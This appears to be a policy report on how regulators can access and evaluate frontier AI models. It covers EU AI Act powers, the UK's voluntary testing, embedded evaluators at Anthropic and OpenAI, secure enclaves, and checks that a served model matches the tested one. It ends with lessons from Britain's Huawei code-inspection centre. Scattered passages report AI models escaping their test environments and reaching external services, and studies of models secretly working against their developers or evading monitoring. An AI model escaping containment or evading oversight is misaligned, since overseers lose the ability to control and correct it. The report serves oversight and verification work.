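The second step is to evaluate the model, which *Article 92* (European Commission) allows on two grounds. The AI Office can check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

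If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. The Commission can require risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern, so it can't do so based on documents alone.

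Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for these models, ignores a request for information, denies access or disobeys a measure under Article 93. The same fines enforce the duty to publish a training-data summary. The maximum is 3% of turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

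### What counts as access to the model

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which other software sends queries) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lists in more detail the kinds of access that the Commission may request.

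| Access the Commission may request | What it could do with that access to Heron |
|---|---|
| API access | Send its own test questions in large numbers |
| Weights and source code | Search for harmful prompts with gradients, or train probes |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state during an interaction | Suppress Heron's awareness of a test and repeat the test |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version and which filters customers get |
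| Every level of access that employees have | Test a helpful-only version, if staff use one |

The list is not exhaustive, but the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without them, a company could provide an interface too slow for the thousands of conversations a reviewer needs. More generally, the company must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

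The Commission can also require the company to stop logging what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret from the company, but also makes it harder for the company to notice a stolen password or an evaluator misusing the model. The regulation doesn't require anyone else to keep a record, which seems a gap, especially if the evaluators are testing a model without safeguards.

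The list also omits training data and retraining. The Commission would probably have to request the training data under Article 91. It could argue that retraining falls under access to the weights, or under employee-level access if the company's own engineers can do it, but mentioning retraining explicitly would have been safer.

A developer might also object that the regulation goes further than the Act, because under EU law an implementing regulation can fill in the details of the law it implements but cannot extend it. The Commission would answer that weights are an "appropriate technical means" and that it can hardly evaluate some risks without them. This answer would probably succeed, because Article 92 is worded broadly. Neither the Act nor the regulation specifies whether the Commission would examine the weights on the company's servers or receive a copy.

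### Outside experts and secrecy

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, select from people who answer an open call, or hire experts through public procurement. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 panel members, mostly academics.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since much of their experience comes from working with the developers. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment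 if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

Article 78 of the Act requires the European Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, must keep the data secure, and must delete the data when they are no longer needed. The Commission extends these duties to outside experts and must check their security arrangements before appointing them. For Heron's weights, the main dispute could be over what is "strictly necessary", because the Commission would have to explain what it could learn only from the internals.

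### The developer's right to be heard

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the company can see nearly all of the Commission's evidence unredacted if they agree not to show it to the company.

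The implementing regulation sets out no such procedure before a demand for access. The company can ask for more time or challenge the decision in court, but a court challenge doesn't by itself suspend the demand.

Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the company appears to have broken the Act. Evidence that Heron is dangerous would therefore not be enough without signs of a violation, such as an inadequate risk assessment.

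The Commission can reopen a case that it closed relying on incomplete or misleading information. It generally has five years to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A company that hides a bad test result therefore risks a penalty long after the model has gone on sale.

### What the Commission has asked for so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies received one, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

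The requests covered how companies protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

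On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

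Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. If so, requests under Article 91 can't fill the gap, because companies can't hand over information they never collected. Soares writes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models reached RubyGems, a software distribution service.

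It is unclear whether the Commission has demanded access to any model under Article 92. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions only requests for information. It also describes an open letter urging the Commission to follow those requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. The letter was apparently written without knowledge of any demand for access, but the Commission might not announce one.

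The slow start may be partly due to a staff shortage. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has since announced 38 more staff for the office. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company employees, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but the implementing regulation sets out no procedure for compelling an interview.

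### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

A safety case is most useful before a release, when the developer can still change its plans. But lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's powers apply that early.

Those who say they don't rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including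 the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, have likewise warned that current rules do not cover testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

The Commission has given different accounts of how the Act applies before a model's release. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, which would cover Heron for months before its release. But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. On this narrower view, an alarming result in a secure laboratory would not give the Commission jurisdiction.

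The text gives the Commission some support. Developers must notify it when they learn that a model in development will meet the threshold for systemic risk, so at least one duty can start before release. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase was meant for planned trials outside a laboratory and doesn't clearly cover an accidental break-in.

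A related dispute is whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses internally and never sells. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four arguments that it does, along with possible objections. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover them. The question is urgent because, if the Act applied only after a product launch, it would not cover the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

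The EU's courts have not decided either question. Even under the narrow reading, the Commission could demand the results of Heron's pre-release tests once the model was on sale. But it would receive them after the release decision, which would be too late to stop copies from spreading if the company had published the model's weights.

### The United Kingdom's voluntary approach

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK government's technology department, has no legal power to make a developer submit a frontier model for testing. Other British bodies have compulsory powers for narrower purposes. The Information Commissioner can inspect how a company handles personal data, for example, and the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information from online services covered by the Online Safety Act. Neither power would reliably cover Heron's biology tests.

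The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Its government repeated the plan in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme. But the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

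The argument for keeping the system voluntary is based on what the Institute has obtained, including early access to GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off. In May 2026 the Commission was still negotiating for any access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the Institute had already tested, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Companies may share more with testers who can't fine them, and agreements can change faster than a statute when a new kind of model appears. A British mandate might also have limited force against a company whose staff and servers are in the United States, since the company could delay its British release.

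However, the Institute's record comes from companies that chose to cooperate, so it provides little evidence of how a developer would respond if the Institute were likely to find something that could stop a profitable release. The Institute had no right to insist on more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it can't demand documents that might show a failed test. A statute would put every developer under the same duty, including those that have never agreed to testing.

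Parliament could keep the voluntary tests and give a separate regulator the power to demand access when a company refuses or offers too little. The Institute's researchers could then keep working with companies without having to punish them. Companies may be less open with testers if they expect the findings to reach the regulator, but they could no longer end an inquiry by refusing access, as they can now. Using the power would also require skilled staff, and the UK starts from a stronger position than the EU did in August 2026 because the Institute already knows how to test these models.

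## Should reviewers work inside the company or take a copy away?

A regulator with the legal right to examine Heron's weights still has to decide where to do it. The choice affects how easily someone could steal the model, whether the company learns the test questions, and how much the reviewer depends on the company's goodwill. There are five main arrangements:

- **Remote queries.** The model stays on the developer's servers and the reviewer works with it over the internet.
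- **A secure room.** The reviewer visits for a few days and uses the company's machines, as the newspapers' experts do with OpenAI's training data.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The reviewer's staff work inside the company for months, with desks and accounts like those of employees.
- **A neutral secure environment.** The developer loads the model and the reviewer loads the tests onto computers that keep each side's material hidden from the other.
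- **Transfer.** The reviewer receives a copy and runs it on their own machines.

| | Remote queries | Secure room | Embedded evaluators | Neutral environment | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Medium: the company can limit or end access | Low: the company picks the files and the hours | Mixed: they see the most but depend on the company daily | High, if neither side runs it | Highest |
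| Secrecy of the developer's artifacts | High | High | Medium: evaluators remember what they read | High, if the hardware is sound | Low: depends on the reviewer's security |
| Secrecy of the reviewer's tests | Low | Low | Low | High, if the hardware is sound | Highest |
| Computing power | The developer's | The developer's | The developer's | Someone has to rent or build it | The reviewer has to buy it |
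| Cost | Low | Moderate | High, mostly in skilled staff | High at first | Highest for a frontier model |
| Exposure to theft | Lowest | Low | Low to medium | Medium: there may be another site to guard | Highest |

These ratings are rough, and a contract can change some of them. For example, a developer can promise not to log a reviewer's questions, and the EU can require this, but the reviewer would find it hard to confirm that the developer complied.

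Some test questions are classified, so reviewers cannot legally type them into a company's ordinary service. When the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024, it did so in a top-secret computing environment. A reviewer with classified questions about pathogens would need to test Heron in a similar environment.

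Giving reviewers their own copy makes them a target for attackers. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Attackers would have a much stronger reason to target a reviewer that held Heron's weights.

### Lessons from bank examiners

In 2026, companies and evaluators argued most about embedding reviewers, which supporters often compare to bank supervision. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and keeps permanent teams at the largest ones. Examiners plan each year's reviews, in which they read board papers and internal audits, sample loan files, question managers and check how the bank measures its risks. They rate the bank from 1 to 5 on capital, management and other areas, and can require it to fix problems. Federal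 law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees and can't send the examiners away, although a bank can sometimes change its regulator by changing its charter.

Examiners who spend years at one bank may start to see things as the bank does, which is a form of regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks, partly because they needed the banks' goodwill to get information. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said it dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal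 grounds.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides better evidence. Federal and state examiners alternate at many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare their ratings of the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. The study linked the states' leniency mainly to concern for local economies, and found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. An examiner's employer therefore seems to affect the examiner's judgment, even without a bribe or anything like one.

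Supervision still appears to do some good. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans and did not grow more slowly. But even a large team can miss a lot. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades run from London. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had told the OCC very little about those trades.

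### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same.

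Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders should be present during development. It says tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the attack arose much earlier.

The companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

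Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to redactions without revealing what the company removed.

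Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects secrets but prevents the team from asking most of its colleagues to check a worrying result.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest, needs approval to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons. For a claim like Heron's, that review would be the most important.

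In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

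METR is in a stronger position because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though companies give it free use of their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it still isn't independent enough. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's power to do this seems the most serious problem, because a bank can't revoke its examiners' authority.

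The team also has only six people. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that is too few to audit a frontier company and that reading its internal documents would take most of their time. They can probably examine one well-chosen claim thoroughly, which is closer to what a safety case requires.

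Deep access has already produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder McCandlish as saying that the study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the new terms.

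### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assessing its monitoring.
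- **Transluce** is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- **Goodfire** is analysing models' internals during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview and can refuse them information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none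 of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation of an unusual rule on interviews. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it would weaken interviews, which are the best check on a missing test result. If one of Heron's engineers told an evaluator that the company had left out a bad result, the evaluator couldn't publish the claim unless the company confirmed it or the evaluator found the log.

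OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. While negotiating these contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

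Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because apart from its length, Apollo's arrangement resembles a secure room more than a job at the company. However, OpenAI has borrowed one useful idea from banking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". American law similarly bars senior examiners, for one year, from taking a job with a bank they recently supervised.

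### Computers that neither side can look inside

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the processor, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. A developer could put Heron's weights into an enclave, the reviewer could add secret questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Each side could inspect the software beforehand to check that it copies nothing else out.

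OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of Claude. The two sides ran a test without revealing their material to each other, but the pilot did not show that the method works for a frontier model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, 2025) describes a similar prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, a freely available model.

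A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips found that protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than about 7%, so speed is not the main obstacle. But a frontier model may run on many chips at once, and the connections between them need protection too. An enclave also suits fixed tests better than open-ended research, because every new tool a reviewer wants to use could leak the weights and needs checking.

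Physical attacks are a greater concern. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which Heron's developer would have if the enclave were in its own data centre. Putting the enclave at a site run by someone else reduces that danger, but then the encrypted weights have to leave the company.

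### Is it the model that customers use?

Under any of these arrangements, the company could show the reviewer a safer model than the one it sells. Reviewers can take several steps to make this harder.

**A commitment to the weights.** Before the review, the developer computes a digital fingerprint from the weights *w* and a long random number *r*:

C = H(w, r)

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The developer gives C to the reviewer. The random number stops anyone from confirming a guess about the weights, and the developer can't later find different weights that produce the same C. Heron's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, filters and the settings that control how it chooses words, so the commitment should cover those too. The commitment proves only that the developer chose some particular files, which may not be the ones it tests or sells.

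**The tests can run inside attested hardware.** Attestation is a signed statement from a processor about the software it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the test software starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, adds a number the reviewer has just sent so that the company can't reuse an old statement, and signs both. The software then loads the weights, checks that they match C and runs the tests. If the signature is valid, the results came from the committed files. This assumes that the manufacturer is honest, the software has no serious bugs and nobody has extracted the chip's key. It also doesn't prove anything about the computers that serve Heron's customers.

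The reviewer next sends the same prompts to the attested copy and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public service. Language models choose words partly at random, so the answers will differ even if the models are identical, and the reviewer has to compare the two distributions of answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a measure of similarity, k, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. If x and x′ are answers from the attested copy, and y and y′ are answers from the public service, then:

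D² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and D² is close to zero. To find out how large D² could be by chance, the reviewer shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates D² after each shuffle.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the kinds of change the researchers tried. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. A company may have compressed the model to save money, so such a difference does not prove deceit.

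The test is weak at detecting occasional substitution. If the public service uses another model for a fraction f of requests, D² shrinks to f² times its value for a complete swap. At f = 10%, D² is 1% as large, and the reviewer needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) likewise found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting subtle or randomised substitutions. A company that recognises the reviewer's accounts could also send their requests to the approved model and everyone else's to another.

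Attesting the public servers would be stronger. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles some AI requests from Apple devices, which send data only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. Heron's servers could prove in the same way that they had loaded the files behind C. Customers' software would have to refuse any server that couldn't, and the proof would not cover models the company uses internally.

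The developer can instead use a **zero-knowledge proof** to show mathematically that an answer came from the committed weights, without revealing them or requiring anyone to trust a chip. However, these proofs are slow to generate. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reported 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but Heron is probably far larger than either model.

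Spot checks would reduce the computing time. The service could sign every answer, and the reviewer could later pick some at random and demand proofs. If 1% of answers came from another model, about 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 21 hours each, those proofs would take one machine about 260 days, or 30 machines about nine days. These proofs also usually replace the model's arithmetic with a simplified version, so the company would have to show that the simplification doesn't change the answers. Even a perfect proof would establish only which model answered, not whether the model was safe.

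Embedded evaluators can do a cheaper check by picking, without warning, some of the servers that handle customers' requests and comparing the files on them with C. This works only if the company gives them a complete list of its servers, which they could check against its electricity and computing bills.

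## What did government centres for inspecting foreign firms' code achieve?

British engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) struggled for years to show that the code they had inspected was the code running in the country's telecoms networks. The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment for Britain's phone and broadband networks, and officials feared that the Chinese state might use it to spy or to cut off service. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei let the centre examine its source code for weaknesses.

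### Huawei's staff under government oversight

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself. The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll but created an Oversight Board in early 2014. TechCentral.ie's *No evidence Huawei is spying on UK* says this followed worries about the transparency of the centre's work. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach agreement, but GCHQ had the final say.

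The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* describes several measures meant to keep Huawei's headquarters at a distance:

- Permanent staff had to pass the same security vetting as members of the intelligence services.
- GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers. Its officials held two of the three full places on the panel that chose a new managing director, and Huawei's head of cyber security had the other. Huawei then ratified the choice.
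- The centre ran its own system of grades and promotions, so an engineer who found an embarrassing flaw did not need a Huawei manager's approval to advance.
- GCHQ signed off the list of products to evaluate each year.

The government also paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year. The auditors mostly found small problems, such as late deliveries from Huawei. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, separately reviewed the quality of the centre's technical work, which the audits didn't cover.

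The centre had 30 staff in early 2016 and 39 by the end of 2019. Staff had Huawei's source code and hardware, and built copies of operators' networks that they could attack. They wrote tools to scan the code because there was too much to read.

Officials could also inspect Huawei's own systems. When NCSC staff visited Shanghai in 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components. The staff then chose a widely used component, the encryption library OpenSSL, and had engineers search for it in the live development database. They learned more from this search than from the presentation. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the search showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known security flaws.

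### Binary equivalence

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the form that telecoms equipment can run. If Huawei had given the centre clean source code and shipped a binary made from different code, inspectors would have learned nothing about the software running in Britain's networks. Binary equivalence means showing that the inspected source code produces the binary in use.

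The engineers check the binary Huawei released by building their own with the source code, compiler and settings that Huawei supplies, then comparing the two. The binaries may differ, because a compiler may insert details such as the build time, but the engineers must be able to explain every difference.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code, covering the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year, by which time the centre had been inspecting incomplete code for about six years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* notes that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

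Even the full code was not enough to verify Huawei's products, because the company could not reliably rebuild them. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its outdated compilers could produce different binaries from the same source code. After much effort, the two sides built one product repeatably, but no operator could install that version because it depended on software versions that British networks did not have.

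By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all officially released network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the company was still achieving it through a special project for British customers, and the NCSC doubted that this would last. Binary equivalence also ensures only that reviewers have examined the source code of the product being sold, not that the code is good.

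### What the board reported each year

| Report | Verdict | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The centre had met its obligations | Few technical details |
| 2016 | The centre had provided assurance that risks were "sufficiently mitigated" | Code quality improving, but below good industry practice |
| 2017 | Assurance had limits | Incomplete source code and builds that Huawei could not repeat |
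| 2018 | Only limited assurance | Build problems, and critical software that would soon lose support |
| 2019 | Only limited assurance | "Serious and systematic" defects, with no material progress |
| 2020 | Only limited assurance | Limited progress, and more vulnerabilities than the year before |
| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality | Strong progress on several specific problems |

TechCentral.ie reported the first verdict as an "all clear", but the evidence didn't justify that much confidence. The Register (2015) pointed out that the document mainly confirmed that the centre was properly run, and didn't discuss the technology or threats the centre investigated.

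The later reports were much more specific. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the newer one, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

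The engineers also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory. Unsafe versions of these functions don't check whether the data fit in the space available, so an attacker may be able to overwrite other parts of memory. About 11% of the direct calls to these functions in the base station's binary used unsafe versions, which broke Huawei's own rules. In some places, programmers had redefined a function whose name marked it as safe so that it called an unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

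Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, but by the end of 2019 the NCSC had seen no credible plan for the money. The company was better at fixing individual faults. When the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei corrected them on time, but it also added a command that switched off other protections.

Some repairs were slow because they involved hardware across the whole country. Many circuit boards ran an old operating system whose supplier was about to end normal support. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, they dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life. That left a quarter to fix more than three years after the NCSC identified the problem.

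### Why Britain restricted Huawei in 2020

The centre's findings did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020, after two reports had given only limited assurance, the government still allowed Huawei a restricted role in 5G networks. It excluded the company from the most sensitive parts, capped its share of the rest at 35%, and required the centre's work to continue.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, making it much harder for Huawei to obtain chips designed or made with American technology. In July the British government told operators not to buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. According to the board's 2021 report, the NCSC based its new advice on a concern that the American rules would leave the NCSC and the centre unable to provide sufficient assurance for some products.

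The sanctions were therefore the immediate cause, but the centre's earlier work helps explain why they mattered so much. The NCSC had said it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre knew the defects in Huawei's existing equipment fairly well. New components would make much of that knowledge obsolete. In late 2019 the centre had begun examining products redesigned to avoid American parts, and found it would need to put much more effort into hardware.

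This official explanation may be incomplete, because American officials and some of the government's own MPs had been pressing for a ban. The Oversight Board had no part in the 2020 decisions.

American sanctions also applied to the centre, because it was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary. The sanctions delayed some of its purchases of testing tools, and in November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, still owned by Huawei, that was not on the sanctions list.

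### Kaspersky, Microsoft and TikTok

Other companies have opened their code to outsiders on different terms.

| Scheme | Who can inspect, and how | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky's transparency centres, since 2018 | Governments and business customers can read the Russian company's antivirus code and updates on its premises, and compare a fresh build with the released software | The United States banned new sales in 2024 |
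| Microsoft's Government Security Program, since 2003 | Governments, including those of Russia and China, can read Windows code under confidentiality agreements | Many governments joined, but the programme has no regular public verdicts |
| Oracle's review of TikTok, since 2022 | Oracle, an American software company, inspects the app's code and hosts American users' data | Congress still required a sale, and Oracle became a part-owner in 2026 |

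The US Commerce Department worried about Russia's power over Kaspersky, and inspecting the code could not remove that power. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and updates itself constantly, so finding one version clean gives little protection if the state can later order a malicious update. China appears to have had a similar concern about Microsoft. It joined the company's code-inspection programme in 2003 but barred Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014.

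The size of TikTok's code was also a problem. The US Justice Department told a court in 2024 that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. By then, much of the code would have changed. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Under the announced terms, Oracle continues to review the code but also owns 15% of the venture. This gives it a financial interest in the product it inspects, so a published verdict from someone else would be more convincing.

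### Real findings and false comfort

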